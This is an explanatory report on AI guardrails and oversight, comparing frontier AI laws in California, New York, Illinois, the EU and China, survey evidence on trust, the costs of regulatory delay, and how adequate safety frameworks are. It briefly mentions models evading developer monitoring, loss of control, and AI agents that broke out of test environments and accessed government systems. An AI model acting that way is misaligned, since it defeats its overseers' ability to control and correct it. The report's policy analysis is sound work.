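# Guardrails and oversight for AI: does public benefit depend on them, and which mechanisms would be adequate?

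## What guardrails and oversight are, and which exist

Guardrails on AI are rules or technical limits meant to keep an AI system, or the company that develops it, within set bounds. Oversight means that someone other than the developer checks the system or the company and has some power to act on the findings. Many governments, researchers and AI companies believe the public will benefit from AI only with both. Since 2023 the European Union, China and three US states have written parts of that view into law, while the UK and the US federal government have relied mostly on existing powers and voluntary testing.

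A country can have guardrails with very little oversight. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen is a guardrail. So is a law that requires a company to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. California and Illinois have nearly the same guardrail, but oversight is considerably stronger in Illinois. Both states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California lets the company decide how far to involve outside testers, and state officials read the incident reports it sends them. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, a duty that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes as unique in the United States.

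Guardrails also differ in when they act. Safety standards, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and licences act before anyone is hurt, while fines, lawsuits and recalls mostly act afterwards. Acting early can prevent irreversible harm, but officials have to guess which dangers are real, and the rules also burden harmless developers. Acting late lets courts and regulators work from facts, provided that someone can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma because early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. California responded by making companies disclose more now, so that later rules have evidence to draw on. Incident reporting works in a similar way, since a report follows a failure and is useful mainly for preventing future ones.

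### Where in a model's life each mechanism can apply

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a network and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights. Outsiders can learn little about how a half-trained model behaves, but the size of the training run can be measured, so the rules that decide which developers a law covers apply at this stage, as would a licence to train. The three state laws cover anyone who has started training a large enough model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

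The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, often before the public hears of it. A model with access to internal systems might evade the company's monitoring, and someone might steal the weights. Release rules don't cover this stage because the state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The laws therefore have separate rules for internal use. The largest developers must cover it in their frameworks and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months. Developers can set a different schedule by writing to the state in California, but they need the state's agreement in New York and Illinois.

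Most proposals focus on release, the last moment when the developer holds the only copy of the model. Evaluation, licensing and public disclosure can all apply at this stage. The state laws require a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company may publish it on the day of release, and nobody has to approve it. At the federal level, testing before release is voluntary. CSIS lists five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) that have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models.

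Once people are using a model, the mechanisms that apply include incident reporting, liability, powers to halt the model, and rules for particular uses. These work best while the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can change or withdraw it.

Modification is the hardest stage to govern. Customers retrain models on their own data, and if the developer has published the weights (an open-weight model), anyone can copy, run and alter the model. No order to the developer can recall those copies, so almost all the useful checking has to happen before publication. The state laws require developers to file a new report when they substantially modify a model, but mostly don't cover changes made by others. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency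 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The EU places light transparency duties on those who retrain a model.

### Why frontier models have their own rules

Many US state AI laws regulate particular uses of AI rather than the most advanced models. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, were the most active subject in 2026, with 14 states enacting laws on them or something similar, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Other laws cover automated decisions about people or AI in mental health care. These rules apply mainly to whoever offers the service, which is sensible because the harm depends on the setting. If a hiring tool ranks women lower, for example, the employer chose to use it, and employment law already recognizes this as discrimination.

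That approach fails for a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, describes the wider class of foundation models as costly to produce and able to power many different applications. The same model may power a hospital's chatbot and a bank's coding assistant. If it can help someone build a biological weapon, that danger does not arise from either use, and neither the hospital nor the bank has the access or the staff to test for it. The developer has both, which is the case for regulating the developer directly.

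The American laws keep this category narrow. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three sorts:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
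- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already public elsewhere does not count, nor does lawful activity of the federal government.

Much present harm falls outside that definition. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) find that frontier AI already does tangible harm through crime, false information and damage to critical systems, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The frontier laws won't help someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam. The EU's code of practice for developers is broader and includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The narrower American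 approach is defensible, since other laws deal with fraud and few deal with a model that escapes its developer's control. But it means these statutes should be judged as protection against rare, extreme events and not as general AI law.

### How thresholds decide who is covered

A legislature that wants to regulate "the most capable models" needs a test that a company can apply to itself. The usual test is training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a figure that dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further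 rounds of training.

California's SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold, according to the statute's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. A company with less revenue that trains an equally large model is exempt from those duties, but it must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

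Computation is an attractive measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts, but it is a rough measure of danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the criticism that a fixed threshold misses smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training, and Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. In May 2026, CSIS reports, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Of these, only Grok 3 was among the eight examples of frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues had named a year earlier, which included DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. CSIS infers that California's law covers just two companies, xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because Epoch AI works from outside estimates, whereas the law is based on the computation a developer actually used or intends to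 use. Outsiders cannot readily tell which companies are covered, which is itself a weakness.

Other drafters have tried to cover capable models that fall below a compute threshold. A pending Michigan bill bases its threshold on spending, at more than $5 million on the model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover cheap but capable models such as R1. The EU sets its upper threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and lets its AI Office designate a smaller model directly. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

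Qiao and colleagues define the frontier by what models can do and set no fixed figure for computation. This definition works better in a study than in a law, because a developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric itself as well as the number.

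### The laws as they stand in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Who is covered | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models from about 10²³ operations; upper tier from 10²⁵ or by designation | All: technical documentation, copyright policy. Upper tier: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
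| California | SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds | Similar, plus registration with a state office and a share of its costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
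| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Content rules; security assessment and algorithm filing for services able to sway public opinion | 15 August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Firms already under existing regulators | Existing law; voluntary model testing | – |
| United States (federal) | No frontier statute | – | Voluntary model testing | – |

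Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect, so evidence of their results is limited to less than a year in one state. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect a year later, as does the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit clauses in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect in 2028.

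None of the three states specifies how safe a model must be. Each company writes its own framework, and the law requires the company to follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. New York comes closest to requiring a permit, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But this is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

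The EU's duties are broader on paper, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. China's Interim Measures apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, whatever the size of the model. They don't cover a company that keeps its model in-house, whereas internal deployment is a concern in the US. In the UK, a 2023 government white paper left AI to existing regulators under their existing powers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers.

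In Washington the dispute is over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the Trump administration has since pressed for a light national statute that would displace them. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would create federal duties for large developers and, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) gives the case for preemption, which is that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into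 a federal ceiling.

The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weak at present for frontier models. The three states share thresholds and definitions, and all of them accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis of a de facto national standard. The June draft would also leave in place state laws on the use of AI, which make up much of what the states have passed. But on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026).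 If California adopts them and other states do not, developers will face a real patchwork.

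## Does public benefit from AI depend on guardrails?

People who say that the public will benefit from AI only with guardrails may mean that without them AI will do more harm than good (the strong claim), or only that guardrails raise the benefit the public can expect, even if AI would do some good without them (the weak claim). The strong claim would justify almost any guardrail, even a slow and expensive one, whereas under the weak claim each guardrail must be shown to prevent more harm than it causes through delay and expense.

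In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts trust at the centre of the argument. The committee reasons that the country must spread AI through its economy to get the full benefit, and that this won't happen if people don't trust it. It then lists ten gaps in British oversight. Former heads of government and AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, put more weight on harm in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a one-page declaration. Economists would add a point about incentives. That gives three premises:

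- Unmanaged harms can cancel the gains from AI.
- People and firms adopt only what they trust, and guardrails increase trust.
- Developers don't bear the full cost of the harm their models do, so the market supplies too little safety.

Any one of these, if true, gives some support to the weak claim. The strong claim is true only if the harms would be larger than all the gains and only guardrails would prevent them.

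### Whether harms can cancel the gains

Most people say they have benefited from AI as it is. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 73% had experienced benefits from AI, while 43% had experienced or witnessed bad outcomes. Among employees whose organisations use AI, 67% thought it had made work more efficient, and 56% of those using it admitted to making mistakes because of it.

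These harms reduce the gains but don't come close to cancelling them. People also answered the survey before the American and European rules for frontier models applied, so the strong claim looks false for the AI of 2024. But people can report only the harms they notice, and someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may never find out. The survey doesn't show what AI does without any guardrails, because data protection, consumer and employment law already applied in many of these countries.

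The strong claim is more plausible for future models that could cause a catastrophe, because a single disaster could outweigh years of ordinary gains. Duncan Cass-Beggs comes close to making this claim in *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?*, a set of expert statements from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Cass-Beggs argues that nobody should be able to develop systems capable of global catastrophe until someone has shown them to be reliably safe, but also that many kinds of AI need little or no regulation. Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. The Commons committee points to AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Those incidents show that developers' controls fail, but they don't show how much harm a failure could cause.

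An accident can also destroy benefits indirectly by turning the public against a whole technology. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors early. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) found that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and that deaths from air pollution made up the largest part of the cost. A developer of safe AI could likewise lose its market because of a rival's accident.

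### Whether people adopt only what they trust

Use of AI has grown fast while trust has stayed low, which complicates the Commons committee's argument. In the 47-country survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. HumanXAI's *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% of Americans said they trust AI rarely or only sometimes, yet the share who never use it had fallen from 33% to 27%. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports that in October 2026, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, while a larger share than either used it weekly.

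Trust in AI can even fall as use rises. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in both 2022 and 2024. More employees were using AI by the second survey, but trust in AI at work had dropped meaningfully in ten of the countries, and in Brazil it fell from 77% to 56%. The researchers attribute this to employees encountering the tools' errors and adjusting their expectations.

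People probably use AI because it is useful, despite their doubts. Using a chatbot to draft an email takes very little trust, because the user can read the draft before sending it. The respondents were also more confident in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society, and someone with both views can still use it every day.

Medicine is different because patients can't easily check a diagnosis. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini surveyed 3,488 US adults for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Yet many Americans ask AI about their health, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). They may accept advice they sought themselves more readily than a decision a hospital makes about them with AI.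 So the premise that people adopt only what they trust is false for casual use, but it may hold where institutions use AI on people and mistakes are serious, which is where much of the promised benefit lies.

It is less clear that guardrails create trust. Gillespie and colleagues modelled how strongly four factors, considered together, predict trust in AI. The strongest by far was a belief that current laws make AI safe, combined with confidence that companies, governments and other bodies will use it in the public interest. This factor scored 0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. However, it mixes opinions of the law with opinions of technology companies. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already like AI may assume that its rules are fine. Finally, the model predicts whether people trust and approve of AI,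 but not whether they use it.

The share of Germans who thought existing rules adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, even though the EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The fall doesn't seem to reflect distrust of the regulator, because Pew Research Center (2025) found that about seven in ten Germans trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 53% across 25 countries. Few of the Act's duties applied by then, so this isn't a fair test of the law, but it does suggest that passing a law is not enough to reassure people.

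Surveys that ask people directly give more encouraging results. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 2,300 Australians said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. But this is a stated intention, and people in many countries have taken up AI quickly without waiting for strong rules.

The surveys are better evidence that the public wants regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, want more regulation and 12% want less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. A democratic government has reason to respond to such views even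 if its rules don't change how much AI people use.

People also care who regulates AI. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry. In the UK, 84% worry that the government will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. Guardrails that the industry appears to have written for itself will probably do little to build trust.

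More trust in AI is not always better. Two-thirds of employees who use AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it. A guardrail that reassured such people without making AI more reliable would do harm. Rules also need someone to check that people follow them. About 67% of employees whose employers ban generative AI admitted to misuse such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools, compared with 33% of those whose employers had no policy. Employers that already had a misuse problem may be more likely to impose a ban, but the bans had not solved it.

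### Whether developers bear the cost of harm

A developer that releases an unsafe model may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has some reason to be careful. But much of the harm can fall on people who aren't its customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model's help. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, a worse one would cost it nothing extra.

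Contracts can also shift liability from developers to the organisations that deploy their systems. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says large developers have "far too much freedom" to do this. It notes that the deploying organisations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm.

AI developers do not bear all the harm they cause, but they also fail to capture most of the good they do. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. A market left alone may therefore supply too little innovation as well as too little safety, and a rule that slows every release would make the shortage of innovation worse. The harm developers do not bear is a good reason to make them pay for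 it, or to check the models most likely to cause it, but a poor reason to slow AI in general.

### The case against guardrails

Opponents reply that guardrails do harm too, and that this harm is harder to see. The public sees the victims when a regulator lets a dangerous product through, but people usually never know they would have benefited from a good product that was held up. Castro, in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, argues that safety should be one goal of AI policy, not the overall objective. Transport policy, for example, aims to reduce accidents but also to get people where they want to go. Castro warns that pausing research or holding back frontier models would make it harder to develop and spread AI at scale.

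Economists have made this argument about drugs for half a century. Until 1962, US law required evidence only that a new drug was safe. Congress then began to require proof that it worked as well. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) studied a 1992 law that sped up approval by letting the US drug regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. It estimated that faster approval saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000 years.

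The argument about nuclear power is that safety rules made reactors slow and expensive to build, so countries burned more coal. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. By that estimate, a country that lost a reactor to rules meant to prevent a rare accident probably lost more lives than it saved.

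Delaying AI could deprive people of a benefit that has already been measured. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If that 33-point gap held in a hospital with 1,000 such patients a month, each month of delay would mean 330 fewer correct diagnoses. The true figure is probably much lower, because real doctors can consult specialists and often correct a wrong diagnosis later, but even a tenth of it would matter across a whole country.

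Another objection is that existing law is enough. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a hospital owes its patients the same care whatever tools it uses. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for this view. When the US regulator moved some types of medical device into a less strictly regulated category, companies produced more and better devices, and injuries did not measurably rise. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because lighter regulation left them more exposed to lawsuits.

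Finally, rules can entrench large firms, which spread the cost of compliance over more customers. The closest precedent is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that new releases fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk that large AI companies would capture their regulators. Castro sees a similar danger in the professions, since health boards dominated by physicians have little incentive to approve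 AI services that compete with physicians.

### How well the objections hold up

The harm from delay depends heavily on how a regulator works. The US drug regulator got faster after 1992 without dropping its tests, mainly because it could afford more reviewers. Clear criteria also help. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind waited about seven months longer for US approval than later ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference, but approval was faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. These results support the claim by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, that clear and predictable governance helps businesses innovate, but they don't support vague rules enforced by an understaffed office.

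The drug evidence is also less one-sided than Peltzman's figures suggest. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s, but also about threefold in the UK, where the rules were looser. The 1962 law therefore probably explains only part of the US decline. Before that law passed, the US regulator had used older rules, which dealt only with safety, to hold back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. A narrow check for serious harm may be justified even if a broader demand for proof of benefit is not.

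The diagnosis study gives little reason to object to frontier rules in particular. Those rules deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and repealing them would remove few of the obstacles to using AI for diagnosis. A hospital would still need evidence that a diagnostic system works on real patients, and many patients would still want a doctor to review its conclusions.

Existing law works well for harms that someone can trace and a company can pay for, such as those from a faulty medical device. It is weaker for other harms, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found British law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators, no single body to coordinate them, and gaps that leave some victims without redress.

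The danger of entrenchment depends on whom the rules cover. The GDPR applied to almost every business that handled personal data, while the American frontier laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Requiring every developer to have a licence would favour incumbents far more than a revenue threshold does. However, companies may limit their growth to stay below a threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. A threshold of $500 million should do less damage, since few AI companies are close to it and those that are have much to gain from growing.

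### What a month's delay would have to prevent

The Commons committee puts the gain from AI at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. If a safety check delayed all of that gain by a month, it would cost about £3.2 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and that the check catches half of all dangerous models. The check then has a 0.5% chance of preventing a disaster, and the delay pays for itself only if the disaster would have cost more than

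£3.17 billion ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) ≈ £630 billion.

The National Audit Office has estimated the lifetime cost of the UK government's Covid-19 measures at about £376 billion. On these assumptions, the check would have to guard against something considerably worse.

But a check on one new model would not delay all the gains from AI, because people would go on using the older ones. If it held back only 5% of the gain, the month would cost about £160 million and the disaster would need to cost about £32 billion. The answer also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, which nobody can measure well:

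| Illustrative chance that the model is dangerous | Harm needed if the check delays all of the gain | Harm needed if it delays 5% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £6.3 trillion | £320 billion |
| 1% | £630 billion | £32 billion |
| 10% | £63 billion | £3.2 billion |

The American state laws set their threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion. Preventing a disaster that cost just over that amount would not justify a month's delay in any row of the table, unless the disaster also killed many people. Routinely delaying every model is therefore hard to defend, except as protection against very large disasters. A delay makes more sense when early tests have already given reason to suspect a problem. A check that runs while the developer prepares for release may cause no delay.

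The calculation leaves out a lot, starting with doubts about the £38 billion. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, summarises work estimating that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The £38 billion comes from the top of that range, which assumes that AI becomes more capable and that businesses adopt it as quickly as people adopted mobile phones. The bottom of the range would be worth about £12 billion a year, and the paper cites another estimate as low as 0.1 points. Its suggestions for getting more out of AI include infrastructure, skills, competition and retraining, but not safety rules or public trust, so it doesn't support the committee's claim that guardrails would unlock the gain.

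In another respect, the calculation understates the cost of guardrails. The £38 billion is growth that accumulates, so the committee estimates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If the check delayed that whole path by a month, annual output would be about £3.2 billion lower in every year of the decade, or roughly £32 billion in total. All the figures in the table would rise about tenfold. A single check is unlikely to delay the whole path, since businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, but a check on every model might.

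The calculation also leaves out factors that would strengthen the case for guardrails. It counts only the UK's output, while a disaster could also kill people and do damage abroad. It excludes any care that developers take because they expect a check, and any adoption that comes from greater trust. But the cost of running the check, the safe models it would wrongly hold back, and the chance that an unchecked foreign model causes the same disaster are also left out, and these would weaken the case.

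### Who gets the gains

A guardrail can pass this test and still leave many people with little benefit from AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people on high incomes had experienced good outcomes from AI, compared with 60% of those on low incomes. More than 80% of high earners used AI tools regularly, but fewer than half of low earners did. People in every income group were about equally likely to have experienced bad outcomes. Only 54% of high earners thought regulation was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% of everyone else, perhaps because poorer people get fewer of the benefits and about as much of the harm.

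Guardrails against harm should therefore help poorer people at least as much as richer ones, but they don't spread the gains. In CIGI's collection, Jeni Tennison expects those already ahead to win by default, including big technology companies and employers that automate their employees' jobs. Testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons protects people who never use AI, but it won't teach them to use it or make up for a lost job. Spreading the gains takes other policies, such as retraining, taxation and public services. AI training would be one place to start, since 70% of high earners in the survey had received some, compared with only 18% of low earners.

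## What makes an oversight mechanism adequate

Compliance assurance is checking that a developer follows its safety framework, and adequacy assurance is checking that the framework is good enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates the two in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law, and would let private firms assess only compliance. An examiner can judge compliance against a fixed, published text, but judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk the public should bear, which ARI thinks only a government may do.

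### How a developer can keep every promise and still be unsafe

Suppose a developer promises to ask each new model 200 written questions about dangerous viruses, and to block the release if the model answers more than 80% correctly. A new model gets 75%, so the developer publishes the score and releases the model. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong. But the questions test what the model knows, not whether it can guide a novice through laboratory work. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 80%, and the developer never promised to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks.

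A company can comply with many existing safety frameworks while doing little to protect the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so they could do nothing and still comply. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small. A company that used such a clause would protect the public less while remaining compliant.

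The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a careful company may write a vague framework. The researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, also helped design the benchmark, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. But vague wording is a problem even for compliance assurance, because an auditor can't tell whether a company has kept a promise with no definite content. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better documents are clearly possible.

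ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is true of the three American state laws, which let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain. The EU's code of practice comes closer. It asks developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and to add a safety margin for errors in testing (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*), though developers still choose the criteria.

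### How other industries decide what risk is acceptable

An adequacy check needs something to check against, so the first criterion is a stated level of acceptable risk. It consists of a harm and the highest probability of that harm that the public should have to bear. Several older industries have one:

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
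| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK industry, workers | Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK industry, public | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
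| UK industry, major accidents | One accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

The aviation and nuclear figures come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The other limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001. HSE's first paper on tolerable risk, in 1988, covered nuclear power, and HSE later extended the approach to industry in general. Its limit for workers allows ten times as much risk as its limit for the public, on whom others impose the risk.

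Between the upper and lower limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A company that stops just under the upper limit has therefore not done its duty. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers still get this wrong.

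For AI, American state laws and company policies set only the severity part of such a limit, not the probability. The state laws set their threshold for a catastrophe close to HSE's threshold for a major accident. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the 12 companies said how likely such an event would have to be before they held a model back.

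Their reason is that nobody can measure the probability. If a system has a true accident rate of *p* a year, its chance of running for *n* years without an accident is about e^(−*pn*). Being 95% confident that the rate is below *p* therefore takes about 3/*p* accident-free years. For HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, that is 15,000 years. Even 100 models running side by side would need 150 years, and developers replace their models within months.

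Nuclear engineers haven't observed each reactor design for 15,000 years either. They estimate the failure rate of the whole plant from those of its pumps, valves and power supplies, which they know from long experience. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Some of the danger from AI also comes from people who deliberately look for weaknesses, so past failures are a poor guide to future ones. Ziosi and colleagues find that data are sparsest for rare and severe events, and that there is no relevant history for loss of control.

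AI companies therefore use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model has a specified dangerous capability. Koessler and colleagues suggest basing these thresholds on a limit on risk. Once the limit is set, analysts trace how a model could lead to the harm. They estimate the capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and then the safeguards that would bring it back down. Day to day, the company tests only for the capability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

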